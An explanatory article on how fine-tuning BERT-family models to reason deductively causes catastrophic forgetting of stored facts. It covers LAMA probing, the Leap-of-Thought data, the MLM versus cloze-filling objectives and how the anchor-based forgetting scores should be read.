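# Catastrophic forgetting in language models fine-tuned to reason, and how it is measured

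## What do masked language models know, and what does it mean for them to forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill that can follow when a neural network trains on something new. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, and training means changing those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network that trains on text and assigns probabilities to words. Its training text mentions many facts, so it can often complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ____" from its weights alone. Developers then usually train the model further for a particular job, which changes the same weights, so the model may lose some of those facts.

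The problem is older than language models. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989 with an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. The result looked odd because people who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a family of memory models and tried several repairs, none of which worked. French traces the problem to the network's single set of shared weights, which is also what lets it generalise.

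### From a sentence to a probability for every word

BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is a masked language model. It trains by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. This task is called masked language modelling, or the MLM objective. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) illustrate it in *BERT* with the sentence "my dog is hairy".

The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It then picks 15% of the token positions at random. Suppose it picks the fourth, "hairy". Eight times in ten, it replaces the word with a special mask symbol, so the model receives "my dog is ____". One time in ten it substitutes a random word ("my dog is apple"), and one time in ten it leaves the word alone. It varies the treatment because the mask symbol never appears in ordinary use, and a model trained to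 predict only at mask symbols would be badly prepared for text without them.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version, BERT-base. Twelve layers of computation rework these lists, and in every layer each position takes in information from the positions to its left and right. What comes out at the fourth position is a final list of numbers, *h*, which summarises what the context implies about the missing word. The output layer compares *h* with a stored list for each word in the vocabulary and so gives every word *w* a score, *z*(*w*). A function called the softmax turns the 30,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

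*p*(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*v*)), with the sum running over every word *v* in the vocabulary.

Suppose the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.02. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 3.9. At a probability of 0.10, it would be 2.3. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This step raises the output score of "hairy" and lowers the scores of all other words, especially those to which the model had given the highest probabilities.

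Devlin and colleagues ran a million such steps, each on a batch of about 128,000 tokens, over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. (They also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows another, which matters less here.) BERT could learn facts from this text without being given a list of them. For example, in a sentence about Dante's birth in Florence, "Florence" might be the hidden word, and weights that made "Florence" probable there gave a lower loss.

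### Asking for facts with a blank

Masked language models are trained to predict missing words, so their knowledge can be tested with cloze prompts, which are sentences with one word removed. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a large collection of these prompts, the LAMA (Language Model Analysis) probe, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They define knowledge operationally, so a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can predict the missing word in "Dante was born in ____". The facts come from four sources, and the table gives the share that each of two sizes of BERT got right before any fine-tuning.

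| Source | What the prompts ask for | Facts tested | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | where and when people were born, and where they died | 5,527 | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| T-REx | 41 kinds of relation from the database Wikidata, such as official languages | 34,039 | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | 16 kinds of common-sense relation, such as what an animal can do | 11,458 | 15.6% | 19.2% |
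| SQuAD | quiz questions rewritten as statements, such as who developed the theory of relativity | 305 | 14.1% | 17.4% |

The percentages are precision at one (P@1), the share of prompts for which the model's most probable word is the correct one. Some later studies call this R@1. Five of the sample predictions that Petroni and colleagues print for BERT-large show how the score works. The model correctly chose "Paris" as the city where the composer Adolphe Adam died, "English" as the official language of Mauritius, and "fly" to complete "Ravens can ____". It missed the other two, ranking "Santos" above the expected "Barcelona" for Dani Alves's football club and "German" above the expected "Swedish" for the language of Carl III. Its P@1 on these five prompts is therefore 60%.

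Every answer in LAMA is a single token. Producing longer answers requires a search procedure with its own settings, and Petroni and colleagues did not want those settings to affect the measurement. They also made all the models choose from the same list of about 21,000 words, because a longer list makes it harder for a model to rank the correct word first.

P@1 is a strict score. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT-large preferred "dogs" to "dog", and the answer counted as wrong. On T-REx, the correct word was among BERT's ten most probable about 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as it came first. Petroni and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because a different prompt may bring out a fact that the chosen one misses. They add that a correct answer may reflect only which words tend to occur together.

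This strictness matters for any study of forgetting because many correct answers are only slightly more probable than the next candidate. In the Mauritius example, BERT-large gave "English" a probability of about 0.55 and "French" about 0.41. A small shift in the weights would reverse that order, and the fact would then count as unknown even though the model had barely changed.

### The same weights, a new loss

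Fine-tuning is a further round of training that starts from the pretrained weights. Devlin and colleagues swap in the inputs and outputs of the new task and update every weight in the model. This takes much less computation than pretraining. They make two to four passes over the new data, often in under an hour on one specialised chip, whereas pretraining took four days on many. Each update to the weights is also small. But the loss is now averaged over only the new examples, so two settings of the weights that do equally well on the new task have the same loss, even if one still produces every fact in LAMA and the other produces none.

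In a model with two facts, we can calculate by hand how learning one disturbs the other. The vocabulary is only "fly" and "swim", and the prompts are "Ravens can ____" and "Penguins can ____". Ravens and penguins are both birds, so their summaries *h* are similar: (1, 0) for ravens and (0.8, 0.6) for penguins. The output layer needs only one pair of weights, *d*, the difference between the stored lists for "fly" and "swim". The score in favour of "fly" is *d* · *h*, which multiplies each number in *d* by the matching number in *h* and adds the results. If *d* starts at (0.4, 0), the model gives "fly" 60% for ravens, which is right, and 58% for penguins, which is wrong.

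Now take one training step on the penguin fact alone, with a step size of 1. The step moves *d* to about (−0.53, −0.70).

| Prompt and correct word | Before | After one step on penguins | With *d* = (0.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravens can fly | 60% | 37% | 62% |
| Penguins can swim | 42% | 70% | 62% |

The model has learned about penguins, but its top answer for ravens has become "swim", though no training example mentioned ravens. The last column shows that some weights get both facts right, so the model did not lack capacity. Training on both facts together would have led towards such weights, but training on penguins alone did nothing to keep the raven answer correct.

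*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for how learning a new example affects an old answer. To a first approximation, a training step on the new example changes the old answer's log probability by the step size times the inner product of two gradients, one for each answer. The old answer becomes more likely if the gradients point the same way and less likely if they oppose each other. In the output layer, the inner product splits into two factors. One measures how far the two examples agree or conflict over which words to raise and lower, and the other is the similarity of their summaries *h*. In the toy model the factors are −0.46 and 0.8, which predicts a change of −0.37 for ravens. The true change is −0.48, and the approximation is loose because the step was large. If the summaries for ravens and penguins had been at right angles,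 the second factor would have been zero and the model would still say that ravens fly. In a real model the layers below the output also change, which adds a second, more diffuse form of the same interference.

Something very similar happens in full-sized models. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one invented text at a time into the training of several language models, repeating it over 20 to 40 consecutive batches. One text ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, where it had earlier given other answers with high confidence. It kept some of its old knowledge, saying that polluted water was "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Prompts about countries or jobs were much less affected than prompts about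 colours, as one would expect if interference depends on similarity. Across 1,320 such texts, the best predictor of the spread was how improbable the key word had been in its context before training. The word leaked into other contexts mostly when that probability was below about one in a thousand. This fits the account of Ren and colleagues, who call it a *collision* when a few updates contradict a confident prediction and do concentrated damage.

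### Lost facts, lost skills and lost formats

A model can score lower after fine-tuning for several reasons, so the score alone doesn't show what the model has forgotten, if anything. The model may no longer produce a particular fact. It may have lost a skill, meaning an ability that applies to many kinds of input, such as predicting hidden words in general. Or it may still have the facts but no longer answer in the form the test requires.

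In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) come close to separating facts from skill. They fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and tested every layer of each model with the LAMA prompts, after training a new output layer for each layer tested. They counted a fact as forgotten only if some layer of the original BERT had produced it and no layer of the fine-tuned model did. By this lenient standard, five fine-tuned models had forgotten between 24% and 55% of what BERT knew, averaged over the four sources, and had gained new facts equal to between 16% and 31% of what it knew. Comparing totals would hide some of the forgetting, because new facts offset lost ones. One model forgot 42% and gained 31%, a net drop of only 11%.

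Wallat and colleagues also measured how well each model still predicted hidden words in Wikipedia text. The original BERT had a loss of 2.12, which corresponds to a typical probability of 12% for the right word. The model that forgot most, after fine-tuning to find answers in a passage, had a loss of 2.93, or about 5%. Because it got worse at both predicting hidden words and recalling facts, the two declines are hard to separate. But a general decline in prediction can't explain the forgetting in two other models, which kept the MLM objective and changed only the training text. They became better at predicting hidden words, with losses of 1.76 and 1.93, and still forgot 24% and 42% of BERT's facts.

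Models can lose formats in a different way. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions, then gave them multiple-choice questions to be answered with A, B, C or D. Each worked solution makes a model slightly more likely to begin its reply with words such as "To solve this", and over many examples the four letters become less likely. Ren and colleagues call this slow process *erosion*. The model may still have the fact needed to choose the right option but fail to reply with its letter. When the mathematics came in a different answer format from the one used for the multiple-choice questions, the models still learned it and largely kept their earlier way of answering. Knowledge of history or chemistry should not depend on how mathematics solutions are laid out, so the damage was mostly to the format.

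With BERT these distinctions are harder to draw, because filling in a blank is both the model's original skill and the format of the test. They become important when the new task also consists of filling in blanks, as deductive reasoning can. In an example from *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the model reads that a bird can fly and that a raven is a bird, and then has to complete "A ____ can fly" with "raven". The input contains everything it needs. BERT-large could already complete "Ravens can ____" from its weights, without any premises, but a loss computed on reasoning problems does nothing to preserve this ability. Training a model to reason over facts could therefore make it forget facts it already knew.

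## How is a masked language model trained to reason deductively?

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. From "A bird can fly" and "A raven is a bird", it follows that "A raven can fly". The premises can be false, though. The inference is also valid if "penguin" replaces "raven", and it then concludes that "A penguin can fly". A model that is good at deduction in this sense reasons from the premises it is given, even when they conflict with the facts in its weights.

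In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, to reason over automatically generated sets of facts and rules. These were written in ordinary English, whereas older reasoning programs needed their premises in a formal notation. The input always contained all the facts and rules the model needed. The models reached 99% accuracy, and more than 95% on problems that required much longer chains of steps than the training problems.

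### Leap-of-Thought

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) wanted models to combine premises in the input with facts stored in their weights. If a user tells the model that mammals have belly buttons, and the model stores the fact that whales are mammals, it should conclude that a whale has a belly button.

A program generates the training examples from existing databases. The examples about categories draw on ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense relations, and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings by category. A separate set about counting uses Wikidata. To make a category example, the program first picks a hypernym fact, which places something in a broader category, such as "A raven is a bird". Then it finds a property of the category, such as "A bird can fly". Finally it applies the rule that members of a category share its properties, which gives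 the hypothesis "A raven can fly". The model has to judge whether the hypothesis is true or false.

The program also adds four distractors, statements that resemble the premises but don't help to prove the hypothesis. For the raven, the full input might look like this, in random order:

| Statement | Role |
|---|---|
| A bird can fly. | the property needed for the conclusion |
| A raven is a bird. | the hypernym fact needed for the conclusion |
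| A fish cannot fly. | distractor: the same property, with another category |
| A raven is not a fish. | distractor: the raven and that other category |
| A raven has a beak. | distractor: something else about ravens |
| A bat can fly. | distractor: something else that flies |

False hypotheses come from the same material. For example, the premises "A fish cannot fly" and "A salmon is a fish" make the hypothesis "A salmon can fly" false. Half of all hypotheses are false. The dataset has 30,906 training examples, 1,289 development examples and 1,289 test examples. The things and properties in the test examples never occur in the training examples, so a model can't pass the test by memorising answers.

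In half of the training examples, the program deletes both statements about what the raven is or is not, so the model has to supply "A raven is a bird" from its weights. When Talmor and colleagues left such hypernym facts in every training example, the model learned to answer "false" whenever one was missing. The distractors are also essential, as one reviewer explained in the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Leap-Of-Thought*. If the input contained only "A bird can fly", a model could answer "true" without knowing what a raven is. When the input also contains "A fish cannot fly", the two statements suggest opposite answers, and the model needs to know that a raven is a bird to choose between them.

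They trained RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT with more pretraining, and tested it with three kinds of input. For comparison, they also tested a RoBERTa model trained on other data (the problems of Clark and colleagues plus yes/no quiz questions) and ESIM, an older type of network whose only pretrained part is a fixed list of numbers for each word.

| What the model can use | RoBERTa-large trained on Leap-of-Thought | RoBERTa trained on other data | ESIM trained on Leap-of-Thought |
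|---|---|---|---|
| the hypothesis, without the relevant premises | 65.2% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| all the premises | 99.7% | 98.4% | 79.8% |
| all the premises except the hypernym facts | 88.8% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

RoBERTa-large scored 65.2% from the hypothesis alone, compared with 50% for guessing, so it could already answer some of the questions without any premises. With every premise in the input, it made almost no mistakes. When it had to supply the hypernym fact itself, it still scored 88.8%. ESIM also improved, from 61.3% to 76.1%, which suggests that part of the gain requires only rough information about which words are similar, such as "raven" and "bird".

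The model could also apply a rule it had not been trained on. Talmor and colleagues wrote 2,528 test examples about parts instead of categories (a hand has cells, cells have atoms, so a hand has atoms). Without further training, RoBERTa-large scored 99.4% when given all the premises and 86.9% when it had to supply one.

### Did the trained model still use its stored facts?

The 88.8% accuracy could have another explanation. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a distractor may give the answer away. For example, "A raven has a beak" hints that ravens are birds. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the subject of the hypothesis with nonsense words such as "foo", accuracy fell to 55.6%. This rules out some shortcuts but not the one the reviewer described, because the nonsense word also removes the link between the hypothesis and the distractor about ravens.

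A second analysis is more convincing. The researchers gave the trained model each missing hypernym statement on its own, without premises, and recorded whether it judged the statement correctly. The raven problem would have two such statements, one about birds and one about fish. The model answered 99.7% of the full problems correctly when it had judged both statements correctly, 70.0% when it had judged one wrong, and 13.0% when it had judged both wrong. If the model had been inferring the answers from the distractors, its mistakes about the category should have mattered much less. The 17% of hypernym statements that it judged wrong also accounted for most of its errors. When the researchers added the correct statements to the input, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%.

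The model could still have learned the conclusions themselves in pretraining. To rule this out, Talmor and colleagues made a version with invented properties, such as "A toucan is a group-1". Accuracy was 95.0% when all the model's relevant beliefs were correct and 7.1% when all were wrong.

RoBERTa-large could still use its knowledge of categories after learning to reason, but the training had partly rehearsed this knowledge. The training set included 2,864 hypotheses without premises, half of them true hypernym facts ("A whale is a mammal") and half false ones ("A whale is a fish"). Half of the ordinary examples also required the model to supply a hypernym fact. Losing this knowledge would have raised the loss, so training tended to preserve it. The test animals were new, so the rehearsal did not teach the particular facts in the test, but it did exercise the same kind of knowledge. The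 result shows that knowledge can survive when the training loss depends on it, but Talmor and colleagues did not compare what the model knew before and after training, or test facts unrelated to the reasoning problems.

Leap-of-Thought also keeps the reasoning short, with at most one step from memory and one from the input. Longer chains are much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to take two, three or four steps without writing them down. They found that the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps.

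### Errors in the data

Generating examples automatically also introduces errors. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) reused the test set but discarded 593 of its 1,289 examples because these contained statements that were mislabelled or had no clear answer. "A flower is a plant", for example, was labelled as never true.

Yuan and colleagues give a stranger example, whose premises include "A holly is a plant" and "A plant is an actor". It follows by the rule that a holly is an actor. The second premise presumably comes from the theatrical sense of "plant", a performer who hides in the audience.

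Such an example still tests deduction, because the conclusion follows from the premises. But training on it pushes the model towards statements that contradict what it learned about holly in pretraining. Some forgetting could therefore come from false sentences in the data rather than from learning to reason. The risk is greatest if the training objective makes the model predict the words of the premises themselves.

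### From true-or-false questions to blanks

Yuan and colleagues worked mainly with BERT-base. They kept the true-or-false version of Leap-of-Thought for one model and turned the dataset into cloze prompts for two others. For example, "A raven can fly" became "A ____ can fly", with "raven" as the correct answer. They made cloze prompts only from true hypotheses, and each answer had to be a single token. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 365 prompts.

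They also built a second dataset from Wikidata5m, which holds 20 million facts from Wikidata. They chose 25 relations and wrote a sentence template for each, such as "[X] is a subclass of [Y]". For every example, their program looked for a thing, its category and a property that the database records for both. The conclusion of each deduction is therefore also a recorded fact, which should avoid mistakes such as concluding that penguins can fly. They kept only examples whose answer is one token in BERT's vocabulary, and used each answer at most 50 times.

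This left 4,124 examples for training, 413 for validation and 314 for testing, all with true conclusions. No test answer occurs as an answer in the training or validation examples, so a model that had only memorised frequent answers would fail.

In both datasets, as in the raven example, the premises contain the answer, so the model only has to pick out the right word from the input.

### Three training objectives

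Yuan and colleagues trained BERT with three different losses. We can compare them using the raven example without distractors: "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird. A raven can fly." It has 16 tokens, counting full stops. *P* stands for the two premises and *h* for the conclusion, or hypothesis.

In classification, the model reads all three sentences and has to output the label *l*, which is "true" here. BERT places a special classification token, known as CLS, at the start of every input, and its final list of 768 numbers serves as a summary of the whole input. A new output layer turns this list into two scores, one for "true" and one for "false", and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is

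*L*(classification) = −log *p*(*l* | *h*, *P*).

Training does not compute a loss for individual words in the three sentences or use the output layer that assigns probabilities to words. It still changes the weights in the twelve layers below, because the summary depends on them.

The MLM objective continues BERT's original training on the new sentences. Let *M* be the random set of selected positions, which can fall anywhere in the premises or the conclusion. BERT predicts the original word *x*ᵢ at each position *i* in *M* from the altered text *x̃*:

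*L*(MLM) = −(1/|*M*|) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x̃*), with the sum running over the positions in *M*.

In the raven example, 15% of the positions is two or three tokens. One draw might select "bird" in the second sentence and "fly" in the third, which trains BERT on a fact about categories and a fact about ravens in the same step. Another might select "can" and a full stop.

The cloze-filling objective leaves the premises intact and always hides the same word. BERT receives *P* and the prompt *c*, "A ____ can fly", and has to predict the answer *a*, "raven":

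*L*(cloze) = −log *p*(*a* | *c*, *P*).

Only this token contributes to the loss. BERT uses the other 15 to make the prediction, but the loss doesn't measure whether BERT could still predict them if they were masked.

| | Classification | MLM objective | Cloze-filling objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | true or false | random hidden words | the answer in the conclusion |
| Where the loss falls in the raven example | the classification token | two or three of the 16 tokens | "raven" in the last sentence |
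| Examples per training step | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| Passes over the training data | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum input length | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |

The MLM and cloze-filling models were trained with the same batch size and number of passes, so any difference in what they forget probably comes from the training objective. The classifier isn't comparable, because its training settings differed and it can no longer fill in blanks.

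A batch of two is very small; Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 when they fine-tuned BERT on a standard set of language tasks, also for three passes. Three passes over the Wikidata training set in batches of two take 6,186 updates. Small batches make the direction of each update more erratic, which might add to the forgetting, but Yuan and colleagues did not vary the batch size.

Cloze-filling also gives BERT much more practice on the test question than the MLM objective does, because BERT predicts the answer in the conclusion on every pass. Under the MLM objective, that word has a 15% chance of being selected for prediction. If the software draws new positions for each pass, BERT predicts the word at least once in three passes for only about 39% of the examples. The rest of the time it practices predicting other words, as in pretraining.

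### The same choice in newer models

Developers of newer masked language models face the same choice about where to apply the loss. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, trained ModernBERT, an updated relative of BERT with 395 million weights, on 20 million examples from many tasks. As in cloze-filling, they hid only the answer token. They worried that this would cause catastrophic forgetting, so in another run they used ordinary random masking for 20% of the examples. The model scored 41.83% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with this mixture and 37.07% without it.

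The benefit of mixing in MLM examples may have little to do with rehearsing old knowledge. In one run, a bug gave every hidden token in the randomly masked examples the same meaningless label, so they contained nothing worth learning. The model scored 43.06%, higher than with the correct labels, and Clavié and colleagues found the same advantage when they repeated the comparison with other random seeds. They suggest that the useless examples kept the model from fitting the task too closely.

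The choice also arises in diffusion language models, which write text by filling in many blanks over several rounds. Fine-tuning usually leaves the user's prompt visible and computes the loss only on words in the response. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gets no practice at filling blanks in the prompt, although its design would allow it. When Nie, Min and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, about 70 times as many as BERT-base, they instead hid random tokens throughout the prompt and response (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026). This is closer to the MLM objective, except that the share of hidden tokens varies from 0 to 100%. They chose this method because it suits responses of varying length, not to prevent forgetting.

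### Scores before and after training

All three objectives produced high scores on the reasoning tests. For the two models that fill in blanks, Yuan and colleagues report R@1, the same measure as P@1:

| Model | Leap-of-Thought | Wikidata set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before reasoning training | 13.15% | 27.07% |
| after training with the MLM objective | 98.36% | 99.04% |
| after training with the cloze-filling objective | 99.73% | 100% |

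The classifier reached 94.72% on the true-or-false version of Leap-of-Thought. It has no earlier score for comparison because its output layer did not exist before training. Larger classifiers did better, with 98.76% for BERT-large and 99.38% for RoBERTa-large, close to the 99.7% reported by Talmor and colleagues.

The MLM and cloze-filling objectives score almost the same on these tests. The gap is three prompts out of 314 on the Wikidata set and about five on Leap-of-Thought. On task scores alone, cloze-filling is slightly better.

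The low starting scores make the improvement look larger than it probably was. Before training, BERT already ranked the correct word among its five most probable for 59% of the Leap-of-Thought prompts and 65% of the Wikidata prompts. Many prompts also have more than one true answer. After reading "A bird can fly", a model could reasonably complete "A ____ can fly" with "bird", but only "raven" is scored as correct. BERT may have partly learned which of several sensible words the test accepts.

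A model may also be able to find the answer without deducing it. In a full Leap-of-Thought example, three of the six statements begin with the subject of the conclusion, as the raven table shows, so a model could often answer correctly by choosing the word that starts the most statements. Yuan and colleagues suspected that their models relied on such patterns, and found that scores dropped sharply when they reworded the premises.

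Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give a more general reason for caution in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They used simple logic problems about meaningless properties, such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and showed that BERT-base can solve all of them with the right weights. They then generated problems in two ways. The rules-first method chose facts and rules and then worked out the answers, while the answers-first method chose answers and then found rules to match. A BERT model trained on rules-first problems solved 95.5% of the hardest new problems of that type, but only 57.3% of the hardest answers-first problems, although the logic was the same. The model had learned statistical clues rather than the logic, for example that a statement is more likely to be provable when a problem contains more rules. Zhang and colleagues cite Leap-of-Thought among the studies whose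 claims about learned reasoning they question.

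## How was the loss of knowledge detected, and how large was it?

The reasoning tests can't measure what knowledge BERT lost, because their premises always contain the answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore needed sentences that BERT could complete from its weights alone and whose completions the reasoning training should not change. They call these sentences anchors of retained knowledge.

An anchor must be close in meaning to the conclusions in the reasoning test, but the deduction BERT learned must not apply to it. In training, BERT learns to infer "A raven can fly" from "A bird can fly", replacing "bird" with a narrower word. The same replacement would be a mistake in "The bird species is decreasing", because the species may not be the raven. A model that has learned to deduce and kept its earlier knowledge should complete this sentence as it did before training.

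### From a Wikipedia sentence to an anchor

Yuan and colleagues built the anchors automatically. We can illustrate the procedure with the word "insect", since one of the anchors in their paper is about fleas.

1. The program takes a target word from the reasoning data and retrieves the ten Wikipedia sentences that match it best. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that adds up points for each query word a sentence contains, with more points for rare words and for short sentences. Suppose that one of the ten is "A flea is a parasitic insect".
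2. It replaces the target word with a hyponym (a narrower term) or a hypernym (a broader one). This might give "A flea is a parasitic beetle".
3. It searches Wikipedia for the altered sentence. If the best match scores 50 or more, a similar sentence probably exists, so the replacement may be legitimate and the program drops the candidate. If the best match scores less than 50, the program keeps the original sentence as an anchor.
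4. The model receives the original sentence with a blank, "A flea is a parasitic ____", and has to supply "insect".

The filter in the third step is meant to ensure that the altered sentence is unlikely to be true, but it only checks whether Wikipedia contains something similar. A true sentence such as "A flea is a parasitic animal" can pass if Wikipedia has nothing like it. Short sentences are also less likely to reach the threshold of 50, because a BM25 score is a sum over words. With the usual settings, a word that occurs in one sentence in 10,000 adds roughly 9 to 13 points. "The raven species is decreasing" has three informative words, so it could score below 50 even if Wikipedia contained an exact copy. The anchors that Yuan and colleagues print are all about that length, so the filter may have removed few sentences like them.

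Another of their examples, "A bird can live up to 100 years", has the same form as "A bird can fly". Applying the rule from the reasoning data gives "A raven can live up to 100 years", and a model needs to know about ravens to reject that conclusion. A model that answers this anchor with a narrower word may be applying the rule it learned.

### Scores by model size and objective

Yuan and colleagues tested three sizes of BERT: DistilBERT (a compressed version with about 66 million weights), BERT-base (110 million), and BERT-large (340 million). They trained each with the MLM objective and, separately, with the cloze-filling objective. The table gives R@1 on the anchors after training.

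| Model | Leap-of-Thought anchors, MLM | Leap-of-Thought anchors, cloze-filling | Wikidata anchors, MLM | Wikidata anchors, cloze-filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 25.86% | 11.79% | 58.33% | 35.61% |
| BERT-base | 23.34% | 6.27% | 65.70% | 41.32% |
| BERT-large | 26.67% | 1.45% | 56.61% | 16.95% |

Every model scored lower on both sets of anchors when trained with the cloze-filling objective than with the other objective. The gap ranged from 14 percentage points (DistilBERT on Leap-of-Thought) to 40 (BERT-large on Wikidata), and on both sets it was wider for larger models. All twelve trained models scored above 98% on the reasoning tests, so those results alone would give a developer no reason to prefer either objective.

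BERT-large did worst of the three models under cloze-filling on both anchor sets, even though a larger model has more room to learn a new task without disturbing old answers. Under the MLM objective, size had no consistent effect. BERT-large did best on the Leap-of-Thought anchors and worst on the Wikidata anchors.

The BERT-large result calls for some caution. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the best run. Yuan and colleagues used batches of only two examples and report one score per model, with no spread across repeated runs. Still, instability could explain the result only if the runs on both datasets were unlucky, and BERT-large learned the reasoning task almost perfectly in both.

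All the models also scored much lower on the Leap-of-Thought anchors than on the Wikidata anchors. The two sets contain different sentences, so one may be easier to forget than the other. The training data also differ. The Leap-of-Thought set includes nonsense such as "A plant is an actor", and it is probably larger. If usable cloze prompts are as common in its training set as in its test set, BERT saw about 8,750 of them, or some 13,000 updates in three passes, compared with 6,186 for Wikidata. The amount of data may not matter much, though, because Wallat and colleagues found that dataset size had little effect on how much BERT forgot when the training objective was always MLM.

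### What the models answered instead

Yuan and colleagues print the top answers to four Leap-of-Thought anchors, with the probability that BERT-base gave to each.

| Anchor | Before training | After MLM | After cloze-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flea is a parasitic ____ | insect (20.1%) | substance (19.5%) | drone (1.9%) |
| Vapour density is a unitless ____ | quantity (34.9%) | quantity (22.0%) | volume (4.1%) |
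| Both sexes have a throat ____ | pouch (51.7%) | -lid (36.1%) | hollow (1.4%) |
| Firefox is a web ____ | browser (91.4%) | browser (88.6%) | browser (32.4%) |

The answer "-lid" is a word ending, which would turn "throat" into "throatlid".

The cloze-filling model still completed only one of the four anchors correctly, Firefox, and the probability it gave "browser" fell from 91% to 32%. This drop does not affect R@1 because "browser" is still the top answer. The MLM model barely changed on the same sentence.

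The probabilities also show the least that the correct word's probability could have fallen when a model got an anchor wrong, because the correct word must now be less probable than the word that beat it. After cloze-filling, "insect" had a probability below 1.9%, less than a tenth of what it had before. "Pouch" fell from 51.7% to below 1.4%, at least a 38-fold drop. These drops are much larger than needed to reverse a near tie. After MLM training, by contrast, "insect" could have fallen only from 20.1% to just under 19.5% and narrowly lost first place. R@1 counts both models as failing on the flea. Yuan and colleagues report top-five and top-ten results for the reasoning tests but only R@1 for the anchors, so we can't tell how many of the MLM model's failures were narrow.

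Two of the cloze-filling model's three wrong answers are narrower terms than the correct ones. A drone is a male bee, and so an insect, and volume is a quantity. The anchors were designed to detect this kind of replacement, which is also to be expected from a model trained for three passes to write "raven" where "bird" would do. Three errors are too few to establish a pattern, but if many of the others are similar, part of the measured loss is a new preference for narrow words, and the model might still retain the fact about fleas.

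The anchors also differ from the training examples in having no premises. In training, the model could always find the answer in the premises, and a further experiment suggests that it came to rely on this. Yuan and colleagues inserted "not" into the conclusions without changing the premises, so that "A ____ can fly" became "A ____ cannot fly" and the original answer should have been wrong. Before training, BERT-base gave the original answer for 18.63% of the Leap-of-Thought prompts. After training, it did so for 98.36% with the MLM objective and 99.73% with cloze-filling. These match the models' scores on the ordinary prompts, so adding "not" seems to have made no difference.

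In one of these prompts, "A ____ is not an actor", the cloze-filling model gave "holly" a probability of 99.99%, although its premises implied that a holly *is* an actor. Its best guess about the flea got only 1.9%. The model was extremely confident when it could take a word from the premises and had almost no preference when it could not. A drop on the anchors could therefore be partly due to the unfamiliar kind of input. Adding irrelevant premises to the anchors would have been one way to check this.

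### Is 77% the right figure?

Yuan and colleagues write that BERT-base "forgets" about 77% of its earlier knowledge after MLM training on Leap-of-Thought. They get this figure by subtracting the anchor score, 23.34%, from 100%. That is correct only if BERT-base completed every anchor correctly before training. In general, if no anchors go from wrong to right,

share forgotten = 1 − (score after training / score before training).

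The losses of 77% with the MLM objective and 94% with cloze-filling assume that BERT-base started at 100%, which would be remarkable for sentences taken from Wikipedia. BERT-base got 31% on the T-REx facts in the LAMA probe, and the published description of how the anchors were built doesn't mention removing the ones it got wrong. If it had started at 60%, it would have forgotten 61% of what it knew with the MLM objective and 90% with cloze-filling.

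The scores, however, suggest there was such a step. Each score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of anchors, so only certain numbers of anchors can produce a given pair of percentages. For BERT-base on Leap-of-Thought, the smallest number that produces both 23.34% and 6.27% is 287. The smallest number is different for each of the other two models.

| Model | Smallest number of Leap-of-Thought anchors that fits both scores | Correct after MLM | Correct after cloze-filling |
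|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 263 | 68 | 31 |
| BERT-base | 287 | 67 | 18 |
| BERT-large | 345 | 92 | 5 |

No single set of 350 or fewer anchors could have produced the scores of any two of these models. The Wikidata scores show the same pattern, and the smallest sets that could have produced them contain 132, 242 and 295 anchors. The three models share a vocabulary, so a test built only from Wikipedia sentences should have given them all the same anchors. Yuan and colleagues probably kept, for each model, only the anchors that it completed correctly before training. This would also explain why the larger models have more anchors, and why BERT-base got all four of the printed examples right. If so, every model started at 100%, and 77% is the correct figure for these anchors.

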